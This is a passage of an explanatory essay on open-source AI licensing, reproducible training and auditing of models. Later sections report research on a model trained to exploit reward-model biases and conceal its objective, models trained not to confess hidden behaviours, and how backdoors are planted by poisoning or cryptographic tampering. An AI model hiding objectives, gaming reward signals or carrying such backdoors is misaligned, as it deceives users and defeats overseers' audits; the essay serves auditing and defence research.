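If source means weights, the hospital can comply easily. It has to publish the weights in the form it would use to make changes, so if it plans to modify the full-precision weights further, it can't publish only a quantised copy. It might instead publish just a LoRA adapter, which contains none of the original weights. The GPL may or may not cover the adapter, depending on whether copyright law treats it as an adaptation of the model or as a separate work. Either way, the letters can stay private, except for any passages the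 model has memorised.

If source means data, the hospital can't publish the model, because the GPL requires the hospital to give everyone the letters under the same licence and medical confidentiality forbids that. Under version 3, people who can't satisfy both the licence and their other legal duties may not distribute the work. The hospital could still use the model internally or let other hospitals use it over a network, since neither involves handing over a copy. It could also ask the original developer for an exception, or train on invented letters that it is free to share.

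The original training data would be a burden too. The hospital could link to somebody else's server, but the GPL would require it to ensure that the data stayed available.

If training data counts as source and the original developer never published it, nobody else could lawfully pass on a model released under the GPL. The developer owns the copyright and so doesn't have to obey its own licence, but everyone else would have to supply data they don't have. This would defeat the licence's purpose of guaranteeing sharing. Developers who put the GPL on weights alone must therefore be assuming that weights are source, and should say so.

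The Free Software Foundation can excuse the use of a nonfree model built on medical records, and it would be more lenient towards the hospital than the data reading of its licence allows. According to FOSS Force, the foundation would still want the software to be free, and the whole application to come in a form that "reasonably and flexibly supports incremental training", or retraining from scratch. The hospital's weights and fine-tuning code would probably be enough for incremental training. But the foundation's moral judgment about using the model doesn't give the hospital permission to distribute it.

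### Terms that may not bind

If the weights have no copyright, Henderson and Lemley say that a copyleft licence becomes "relatively meaningless", because the hospital doesn't need the permission it offers. This matters least for permissive licences, since people could already do nearly everything that MIT allows. It matters more for copyleft, company licences and Responsible AI Licences, which all depend on conditions that somebody may have to enforce.

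A developer could still argue that its terms are a contract. Suppose a company makes Anna accept its terms before she downloads a model. She posts the weights on another site without those terms, and Ben downloads them there. If copyright covered the weights, the company could sue Ben for copying them without permission. If it has only a contract, it could sue Anna but probably not Ben, because he never agreed to the terms. This is a serious weakness, because people routinely copy, merge and fine-tune weights through many generations of models.

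Even the claim against Anna might fail in the United States. Henderson and Lemley explain that federal copyright law overrides some contract claims under state law, and that some courts won't enforce a promise not to copy material that copyright doesn't protect. Terms that forbid people to build competing models could also conflict with competition law. Henderson and Lemley expect those terms to be even harder to enforce than limits on harmful use.

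In 2024 they found that no model developer had gone to court for damages or an order to enforce such terms, despite good opportunities. Almost all licences for Stable Diffusion models prohibited making intimate images of people without their consent, but many users did it anyway. San Francisco's city attorney, rather than a developer, eventually sued websites that used altered open models for this. The drafting of some licences also raises doubts about how seriously their drafters meant to enforce them. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, a lawyer's reading of one Responsible AI Licence, Mitchell (2023) wondered how far the licence's purpose was to express ethical concern rather than to go after unethical users.

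Unenforceable licence terms can still influence people. A large company's lawyers may prefer to follow a licence rather than find out in court whether it is enforceable, and a site such as Hugging Face can remove models that violate a licence. But these pressures work best on people who care about their reputation, so they offer little protection against anyone who means to do harm.

California's AI Transparency Act still relies on contracts. Covered providers must put hidden labels in generated images and other media, and their licences must require licensees to keep the system's ability to add them. A provider who learns that a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. That duty to stop comes from the Act as well as the contract, so it has a stronger legal basis than a developer's own terms. Henderson and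 Lemley would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses directly. They think private terms discourage honest research and competition, and a ban would apply to Ben as well as Anna.

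## Whether a model can be rebuilt from its published parts

A licence that requires source is useful only if the source produces the work. A customer can compile the billing program's text file and compare the result with the program the shop supplied. Someone with a language model's data and training code can try to retrain the model and compare the weights, but the new weights probably won't match the published ones exactly, so that person has to decide how close a match to accept.

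### Three kinds of rebuilding

The strictest goal for a rebuild is bit-identical weights, where every number matches exactly. A looser goal is a model that behaves like the original within a stated tolerance, such as scoring within one percentage point of it on a fixed set of tests. The loosest is a similar model trained on similar data, which is roughly what the Open Source Initiative means by a "substantially equivalent" system.

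An auditor who wants to confirm that a developer used only the data it published needs identical weights, or a good substitute, because any unexplained difference might come from unpublished data. A company that wants to know whether the training recipe works can accept small differences. A hospital that follows another hospital's description but trains on its own patients' records needs only a similar model.

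| What the developer publishes | Identical weights | Same behaviour within a tolerance | Similar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and inference code | Recipients can copy them but not regenerate them | Recipients can copy the model but not regenerate it | Not without data and training code from elsewhere |
| Training code and settings | No | No, unless the code also generates the data | Yes, with other data |
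| Training code and a description of the data | No | Possibly, but nobody can promise it | Yes |
| Training data alone | No | Unlikely | Yes, with newly written code |
| Training data, code and settings | Only with a full record of the run and suitable software | Probably | Yes |

The tolerance is hard to set. An early draft of Glaser's strict rule for Debian, *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, compares an acceptable difference between two models to the difference between two builds of a C program that have their parts joined in a different order or contain different timestamps. Experts can inspect two such builds and agree that they do the same thing, but they can't do that with two sets of 1.7 billion numbers. It would be better to train the model several times from the same data and measure how much the results vary, but that multiplies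 the cost.

A dishonest developer could also exploit a tolerance. If runs on only the declared data differ by half a point on a test, the developer could add a little undeclared data and stay within that range. Hidden behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances might not affect the scores at all.

### Why the same inputs can give different weights

Some of the variation comes from random numbers. Developers can publish the seeds used to generate them, but Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU each turn the same seed into a different sequence. (GPUs are the highly parallel chips that do most of the computation in training.) The order of the data can also depend on how many GPUs are used, since common software divides the text differently when the number changes.

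Fixing the seeds and the data order is not enough to reproduce a model exactly. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) describes a test on small image models in which every run started with the same weights and received the same data in the same order. The trained models still differed because of how the GPU did its arithmetic.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited count of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from an AI company, gives a simple example:

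(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Writing out 0.1 + 10²⁰ exactly takes 22 digits, but the usual format keeps only about 16. The computer drops the 0.1, so subtracting 10²⁰ leaves zero. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. The post also tries 10,000 random orders for summing eight numbers that should add up to exactly zero, and gets 102 different totals.

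Training consists largely of very long sums, which GPUs split into parts and calculate at the same time. Different GPUs split them differently. In some training operations, the chip adds each part as soon as it is ready, so even the same GPU can give a different total the next time. The differences are tiny, but the program uses each total to adjust the weights, then starts the next step from the adjusted weights. Over tens of thousands of steps, the weights of two runs can become increasingly different.

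Donaghy and colleagues list some less obvious reasons why results differ between machines. One chip may multiply and add in a single operation that rounds once, while another uses two operations and rounds twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, but Nvidia's normally keep them. Donaghy and colleagues therefore distinguish determinism, where a program gives the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, where it gives the same result on different kinds of machine. Many training programs have a "deterministic mode", but it offers only determinism.

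Engineers have known for some years how to remove much of this variation from smaller models. Hatta describes how Chen and colleagues, in 2022, recorded the random numbers from one training run, replayed them in another, and replaced the GPU operations that gave varying results. This let them reproduce six open-source models and one commercial model exactly.

### Repeatable answers

Inference, which means running a finished model, can also produce different answers from the same weights. Anyone comparing a rebuilt model with the original therefore needs to know whether a different answer comes from different weights or from the way a server ran the model.

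Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random. Their answers still vary when users turn this off and have the model always take the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with the randomness off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City".

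Thinking Machines Lab traced the varying answers to the number of requests a server handles together. The software splits its sums differently for large and small groups, so a question can get a different answer when the server is busy. Many engineers had blamed GPU cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that this order hardly matters in inference, because the model's calculations there don't depend on it. After the company rewrote the relevant operations to add in the same order whatever the size of the group, all 1,000 answers were identical.

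The fix makes the server slower. With a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after some improvement. The improved version took about 62 per cent longer than the ordinary software. The developers of SGLang, another program for running models, adapted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent, but the tests used different hardware and longer texts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The developers still recommend the repeatable mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

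These results apply to a fixed setup. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results when the GPU type, software, number format and division of the model between GPUs all stay the same. Identical results are harder to get across different types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that achieves this on three generations of Nvidia GPU, but only for a model's linear layers.

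### From repeatable answers to repeatable training

Reinforcement learning also involves inference, since the model generates the attempts it learns from. If one token in an attempt changes, the model learns from different text. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) describes reinforcement learning as especially hard to reproduce, partly for reasons like this.

Developers often use one program to generate the model's attempts and another to adjust its weights. The two programs round numbers differently, so the second computes slightly different probabilities for the attempts than the first did. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems this way, its reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when both programs gave bit-identical results, and also when the lab instead applied a standard statistical correction for the mismatch.

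LMSYS went further and made the whole process repeatable. The SGLang team worked with the developers of slime, a reinforcement-learning program, to train Qwen3-8B twice and got identical training curves. They had to use an older version of one component and switch several others into deterministic modes. At the time, the method didn't work for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token, or when more than two GPUs shared each calculation. It also covered only further training of an existing model, a much smaller job than the initial training.

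### What it would take to rebuild Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a good test of whether a model can be rebuilt because the Allen Institute published nearly everything used to make it. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the larger model at $2.75 million, assuming a price of $2 an hour for each GPU. They also report how they spent the time, so readers can estimate the cost of a rebuild.

| Stage | Time and GPUs | Cost at the same price |
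|---|---|---|
| Main training on 5.5 trillion tokens | 9.5 days on 512, then 35 days on 1,024 | $1.95 million |
| Two parallel runs on selected text, then merged | 1.5 days on 1,024 in total | $74,000 |
| Training on long documents | About 1 day on 1,024 | $49,000 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | About 9 days on 1,024 | $440,000 |

The base model accounts for about $2.1 million. A rebuilder could probably spend much less than the Institute did on the last stage, because the Institute ran each part several times to find good settings, and those settings are now public. The Institute also lost some time in the earlier stages to crashes and restarts, which a rebuilder might or might not avoid.

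This money would probably buy a model with similar abilities, but Donaghy and colleagues don't expect anyone to get the same weights, because the Institute didn't train Olmo 3 with software that rounds the same way everywhere. If the weights differed, the rebuilder couldn't tell whether rounding or undeclared training text caused the difference. So even with one of the most complete releases available, no one can fully prove where the weights came from.

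A larger model would cost more to rebuild. Apertus, a Swiss model, has 70 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 GPUs at once. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, that is about six times as much computing as the main training of Olmo 3. At the same price and efficiency, a rebuild would cost around $12 million. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) say in *Apertus* that the release includes the code, intermediate checkpoints and scripts for reproducing the training data. The team used only openly available sources and removed pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, including pages collected before the opt-out. Outsiders can check that filtering by reading and running the scripts, without training a model.

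Most people who want to study training don't need to rebuild a whole model. The Allen Institute also publishes a sample of 150 billion tokens, less than 3 per cent of the full set, for cheaper experiments. The sample is large enough to test a change to the training recipe on a small model, but not to check the published model.

### Reproducible builds and trust

Free-software developers have dealt with a simpler version of this problem. Most users download programs that a project such as Debian has compiled on its build servers. An attacker who takes control of a server can put malicious code in the compiled programs, and reading the published source won't reveal it.

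Reproducible builds guard against this. Because the same source and tools always give an identical file, several people can independently compile the program and publish a hash of the result. If their hashes match the one for Debian's file, an attacker would have had to compromise all of their machines in the same way to tamper with the file undetected. Users who never compile anything themselves still benefit, as long as somebody else does. The match proves only that the file came from that source, and someone still has to read the source to find out whether it is safe.

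In a June 2026 paper, Hatta argues that AI developers should adopt this practice, and that it should do for AI what copyleft did for ordinary software. Copyleft ties a program to its source, but a licence can't tie weights to their data in the same way, so he wants developers to show by experiment that the data produces the weights. He sets seven requirements.

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
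| R1. Complete list of inputs | Specify the exact data, code, settings, starting weights or seed, tools and hardware |
| R2. Deterministic training | Make the same inputs give the same weights, or state a tolerance and how to test it |
| R3. Known tools and hardware | Tie the run to specific hardware, or supply software that removes the differences |
| R4. Outside confirmation | Have independent organisations retrain or run models and publish hashes |
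| R5. A log of self-improvement | Record every change that a system makes to itself |
| R6. Checks that survive changes | Allow only changes that leave the system reproducible |
| R7. Affordable rules | Start with small models and accept checks of samples |

R5 and R6 concern future systems that rewrite their own training code or choose their own data, while the others apply to models people train now. Hatta calls R6 a research target because no existing design clearly meets it. R1 is stricter than the Open Source Initiative's definition because even a very good description of the data isn't enough to reproduce identical weights.

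Reproducibility can't completely replace copyleft. A company could train a model reproducibly but keep everything secret. It could then check its own work, but its users couldn't check or change anything. Copyleft also gives a copyright holder grounds to sue, whereas training a model that others can't reproduce isn't in itself illegal. Hatta therefore proposes making the first four requirements compulsory for future self-improving systems in areas such as government purchasing, defence and safety-critical medicine. There, the pressure would come from buyers and regulators rather than from a licence.

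### Could only rich firms comply?

Hatta acknowledges that his proposal's strict requirements could help the largest companies, which can most easily pay for the extra computing and record-keeping. He replies that regulators could start with small models, introduce the rules gradually and let a neutral consortium do the checking. He wants the burden to grow with the size of the model, and compares this to the GPL, whose duties depend on what is distributed rather than on the distributor's size.

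OPEN-1B, which appeared three months after Hatta's paper, gives some idea of what exact reproduction requires. The company Gensyn trained this 1.6-billion-weight language model so that others could reproduce every step on different kinds of hardware. Its software does each sum in a fixed order and makes every chip follow the same rounding rules. If one type of chip can't handle a certain kind of number, the others have to treat that number the way that chip does. A single seed determines the order of the training text, regardless of how many GPUs are used.

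The run covered 400 billion tokens and took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs, which would cost about $68,000 at the price Ettinger and colleagues used. In a comparison on the same machines, ordinary software processed about 1.14 million tokens a second, fast enough to finish the run in about four days. Gensyn's software processed about 217,000 tokens a second, or 169,000 when it also calculated a hash of the model's state after each step.

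Gensyn used 8-bit arithmetic to limit the slowdown, and OPEN-1B's loss was about 0.2 higher than that of a version trained with ordinary software at higher precision. OPEN-1B also scores well below OLMo 2 1B, an older Allen Institute model of similar size that was trained on ten times as much text. Donaghy and colleagues say they used less text partly because of the overhead.

A fivefold slowdown would raise the cost of training Olmo 3's base model from $2.1 million to more than $10 million. A large company might pay that for an important product, but a non-profit with a fixed budget would have to train a smaller model or use less data. So I think the objection is right about bit-identical training at present prices. Hatta's comparison with the GPL doesn't really answer it, because supplying source code usually costs a small fraction of what it costs to write the program. The objection is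 much weaker against R1, because keeping a complete list of the data, settings and software takes some care but doesn't make training five times slower.

An auditor can check individual steps of OPEN-1B's training without repeating the whole run, because Gensyn published a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. The auditor starts from a checkpoint, replays a step and compares the hashes. At the speed Gensyn measured, one GPU of the kind it used would need about 15 minutes for a typical step, and a laptop would need far longer. Replaying the whole run on one GPU would take more than two years, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps.

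Their method is the closest thing to a reproducible build for a language model so far, but it depends on Gensyn's library, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. Auditors who don't want to rely on it would have to write another library that rounds in exactly the same way.

### Checking without a full rebuild

Auditors can save money by replaying only some of the steps. Suppose a developer cheated in *k* steps, and an auditor independently gives each step a chance *p* of being replayed. If a replay always reveals a false step, then

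chance of catching the developer = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An auditor who replays a random 1 per cent of the training steps has over a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one false step if there are 500, but only about a 10 per cent chance if there are ten. Sampling is therefore likely to catch a developer who used undeclared data throughout training, but likely to miss one who altered only a few steps.

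The developer may not want to publish the data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how two countries could handle this. The operator of a data centre would give a complete record of a training run to another data centre that both countries trust, which would rerun parts of it. The second centre could check the data, the settings and the network's design without publishing any of them. If its hardware rounded differently, it would have to allow for some difference in the results, but rounding errors would grow less over a short segment than over a whole run.

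*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "proof of training data" as any procedure that lets a developer convince someone else which data produced a set of weights. It proposes methods meant to work with the usual ways of training large models. One relies on the fact that a model temporarily overfits to text it has just trained on. If a page came just before a certain checkpoint, as the developer claims, the checkpoint should have an unusually low loss on that page. The developer must also commit to a random seed in advance, so that it can't choose a convenient one afterwards. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those known from earlier work on proving that training had taken place.

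The overfitting test is better at exposing false claims about data than at finding data the developer didn't mention. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, point out that a model can show the expected signs of overfitting on every declared page and still have learned from others. Testing the declared pages would therefore be little help to a writer who suspects that a developer secretly used her book.

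Liu and Sharma's own method records training as it happens. For each step, a program stores a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the model before and after, and links each entry to the previous one so that nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. It also replays some steps at random. The program computes each fingerprint by combining the model's weights in fixed, randomly chosen ways. Changing only a few weights between steps will almost certainly change the fingerprint. A change designed to keep the fingerprint the same has to affect many weights, which makes it easier to catch in a replay. With access to the training data, a verifier can also check whether a particular text was used or left out.

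This has much less overhead than Gensyn's approach. For a model with two billion weights, training took at most 19 per cent longer and used at most 11 per cent more memory. But the fast version depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge its behaviour. That assumption may be reasonable for researchers who want to compare results fairly, but a government checking a rival's most capable model would probably want a stronger guarantee.

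Cryptographers are working on proofs that wouldn't require this trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights and proves that training on that dataset produced them. Auditors can then request the result of a specific calculation on the hidden data. A hospital could use this to show where its model came from without publishing patients' records. The method is still too slow for large models. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second for each update of a model with 10 million weights, and SmolLM2 has 170 times as many.

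## What an auditor can learn from weights and from data

Even a proof of exactly which data produced a model would not show whether the model behaves badly. An auditor checking for this may have one of three levels of access. With query access, the auditor can send prompts, read the answers, and sometimes see the probability the model assigned to each token. An auditor with the weights can also fine-tune the model and inspect its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. An auditor who also has the training data can search it.

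### The auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested auditors with a game. One team trained a model to pursue an objective without revealing it. Other teams tried to work out what the objective was.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first team made the model, a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The team first trained it on text that included invented documents about a fake University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. It claimed, for instance, that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.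 An auditor might soon notice the odd recipes, but it was harder to discover that all the odd behaviour had a single motive, which was to get high scores from reward models.

The teams' methods included testing the model's behaviour, analysing training data and using interpretability tools, which help people work out what activations represent. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that several teams found the objective, but that they relied heavily on samples of the training data and the team without data failed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the same result in terms of access to the model, reporting that the losing team could only query it, while a winning team had both weights and data.

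The result is hard to interpret. The losing team had neither the weights nor the data, so its failure doesn't show which of them it needed. It may also have been less skilled or less lucky. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a July 2025 post about later work at Anthropic, acknowledges this weakness in the game. People can't play again once they know the answer, and the post calls recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics "near-impossible".

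AI agents can play the game many times, since each can start with no memory of earlier attempts. Anthropic gave its agents chat access, interpretability tools and a way to search the data by meaning. A single agent won 13 per cent of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Data search and interpretability were both key to winning. But Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, which may have inflated these win rates.

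The two tools may have been less separate than they look. The main interpretability tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations into a list of concepts learned from sample text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recall that agents could win when this sample text included the invented Oxford documents, but failed when it didn't. They suspected the tool might be little more than a complicated way of searching for incriminating data.

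In their own runs, agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training did better than agents that could search everything. The first group often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. The second group mostly searched the data from later training, apparently because they expected the fault to come from there. The data made this game fairly easy mainly because some documents described the biases in plain English. When a model picks up a bad habit by accident, its training data may contain no such document.

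### Which questions need which access

Tools that need the weights did less well in a larger test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then tried to identify each behaviour without searching any training data. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which did not read activations, raised this to 58 per cent. It used another AI model to write many openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed activations helped somewhat with the models that were easiest to audit, but did little for the others or made the results worse.

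Sheshadri and colleagues classify plain-text continuation as a method that needs only query access. But many companies let the public use their models only in chat format, while anyone with the weights can give a model any text. Published weights would therefore have helped here, even though the best tool doesn't use the model's internals. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and now dated model that sometimes failed to use good evidence from its tools. A better investigator might learn more from activations.

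Results like these also depend on how researchers planted the behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether tools that work on planted behaviour will work as well on behaviour that arises naturally.

Goyal and colleagues measured how the access an auditor needs varies with the question. They trained small programs to carry out three kinds of audit and varied the programs' access, number of queries and computing power. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Access to the model's internals was decisive in catching a developer who had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Seeing one layer of activations was crucial for detecting lies by four language models, but further layers added little. More queries may therefore make up for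 a lack of internal access in some audits but not in others. The auditor had no training data in any of these experiments.

| What the auditor wants to know | Queries | Weights | Weights and training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat two groups differently? | Yes, with enough queries | Yes | Yes, and perhaps which text taught it to |
| Does it have a hidden objective? | Sometimes | Somewhat more often | More often still, if documents reveal it |
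| Does it have a backdoor? | Usually only by hitting on the trigger | Scanners find some | Searches may also find the poisoned text |
| Did it learn from a particular book? | Only indirect signs, unless it repeats the text | Better indirect signs | Yes, if the data is complete and genuine |
| What caused a fault? | Mostly guesswork | Useful leads | Sometimes the documents responsible |

Auditors can learn more from querying a model if they can also query an earlier version of it. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning. On the model from the auditing game, this picked out words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the invented biases. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) uses a similar comparison to find which task somebody poisoned during fine-tuning, and its first stage needs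 only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. Anyone can make these comparisons when a developer publishes both a base model and the assistant made from it, but not when a company offers only the finished chatbot.

### How few documents can plant a backdoor

A backdoor is harder to find than a flaw that shows up in ordinary use because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Outsiders can plant one by putting poisoned text where developers will collect it. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

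Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker can plant at least one simple backdoor in larger models without poisoning more documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

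Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. In separate experiments, they fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. So the study doesn't establish that 250 documents could plant a complicated behaviour that survives a large company's whole training process. They ran the language-switching experiments on Pythia, a fully open model whose release includes the code, checkpoints and optimiser state, so they could resume the original training halfway through.

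An auditor with the data would still struggle to find 250 poisoned documents by reading. If ordinary documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model trained on around 155 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have less than a 2 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one. Software can search all of them for obvious gibberish, but poisoned text that looks ordinary is harder to spot. The data becomes much more useful once somebody knows the trigger phrase, because they can search for documents that contain it.

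Auditors who have only the weights can use scanners to look for backdoors. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion weights, for testing these scanners. It assumes that the auditor has no training data, because the attacker may have deleted it or the developer may never have published it. Microsoft's scanner tries to recover a little of the missing data from the weights by making a model repeat poisoned examples it has memorised. It then looks for phrases that recur and tests them as triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a good result, but the clean group is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one-in-four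 chance of passing all 13. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of a backdoor's trigger phrase from the weights alone, without running the model. The calculation ranked one of the phrase's tokens first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, one of them a version of SmolLM2. It failed against an attacker who knew the method and trained the model to defeat it.

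### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Suppose a bank pays another company to train a program that decides on loans. A dishonest company could build in a backdoor, so that the program approves any application after a tiny change, such as different last digits in the requested amount. The company could then sell this trick to applicants. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce two theorems about what the bank can detect.

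The first theorem covers a bank that can only query the program. It relies on digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company can give any classifier a backdoor that responds only to inputs carrying a valid signature. As long as nobody can forge signatures, someone who can query both the original and the altered program cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ.

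The second theorem covers a bank that has the weights and the training data too. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Let *D* be any test that runs in a reasonable time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the model. Then

|P(*D* flags a backdoored model) − P(*D* flags an honest model)| ≤ *ε*(*n*)

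Here *n* measures the strength of the construction, like the length of a cryptographic key, and *ε*(*n*) shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any other fixed power of 1/*n* as *n* grows. In practice, no such test does noticeably better than guessing.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model, those built on "random Fourier features" and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. The proofs also rely on the unproven assumption that two mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently. One concerns lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and the other is finding a faint pattern hidden in random data.

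The second theorem means that, for some kinds of model, auditors may miss a backdoor even when they have the weights and data. It leaves open whether anyone could hide such a backdoor in Olmo 3, whose many layers all learn during training. The first theorem applies to any classifier, but it guarantees that a backdoor stays hidden only from people who can't look inside the model. Publishing the weights therefore removes that guarantee, although auditors still have to work out where to look.

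An auditor can't detect the second attack from the training data, because nothing is wrong with the data. Publishing the random numbers afterwards doesn't help either, since the attacker's numbers look random. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or several parties could generate them together, and the company could then prove it trained the model correctly. The customer could also train the finished model a little more to try to disrupt the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature-based kind can survive this.

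An outsider who poisons web pages has less power than a company that controls the training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned examples can't have this kind of cryptographic protection. If training on a set of examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn to recognise them too. An attacker can't avoid this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn, because the model couldn't learn it either. The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, and it concerns working out the rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. An auditor can get these examples by finding the poisoned ones in the training data, but an auditor with only the weights would need another source, such as records of an attack.

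### Tracing an answer back to its source

Auditors more often want to know where an answer came from. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute, helps with this for the institute's fully open models by finding every long stretch of an answer that also appears word for word in the training data (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025).

The data for one of these models contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, far too many to scan for each question. So the institute sorts all positions in the data alphabetically by the text that follows them. This puts every occurrence of a phrase together, like words with the same beginning in a dictionary. A program can then find a phrase in about 42 steps by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search. OLMoTrace looks up the text starting at each position in the answer, keeps the longest and most unusual matches, and shows up to ten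 documents for each. This takes around four and a half seconds for answers averaging about 450 tokens.

In one test, a model solved a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. OLMoTrace found one step of the solution, calculating the number of ways to choose four things from ten, word for word in the model's later training data. The match doesn't show that the model had seen the problem, because many solutions include that calculation. But anyone with the data can search for the problem itself, which matters because a high score means little if the model trained on the test.

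Auditors without the training data have to infer from the model's behaviour whether a question was in it. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncovering the Tells* that the accurate methods for doing this need more than the model's answers. Their method uses only the answers. It concentrates queries on the few tokens that reveal most about whether the model has seen a text, so it needs about a third as many as it would if it spread them evenly across the text. The method can provide evidence about closed models, but finding the question in the data proves it was there.

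Exact matching can miss a test question that has been translated or reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did much worse than another method at tracing passages of code longer than 15 tokens when the variables had been renamed. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. Other methods estimate how much each document influenced an answer, but they take a lot of computation. In April 2025 Google DeepMind's paper described one that researchers had scaled to 160 billion tokens, about 3 per cent of what OLMoTrace searches. Such methods don't distinguish between a document that taught the model a fact and one that affected its style.

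### Checking a filter and finding a fault

According to Debian's text against models without data, nobody can verify whether a model learned from lawful sources without seeing those sources. The same applies to claims about filtering. Suppose the printer company announces that it removed every document about Acme before training its chatbot. An auditor who asks the chatbot about Acme and gets no answer can't tell whether the company filtered the data or merely trained the chatbot not to answer. An auditor with the weights could fine-tune the model on a little text about Acme. If the model then quickly produced many accurate facts about Acme that weren't in the text, the company probably hadn't filtered the data well.

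With the data, the auditor can search for Acme. One clear hit disproves the claim, but finding nothing doesn't fully confirm it, since some pages may not use the name.

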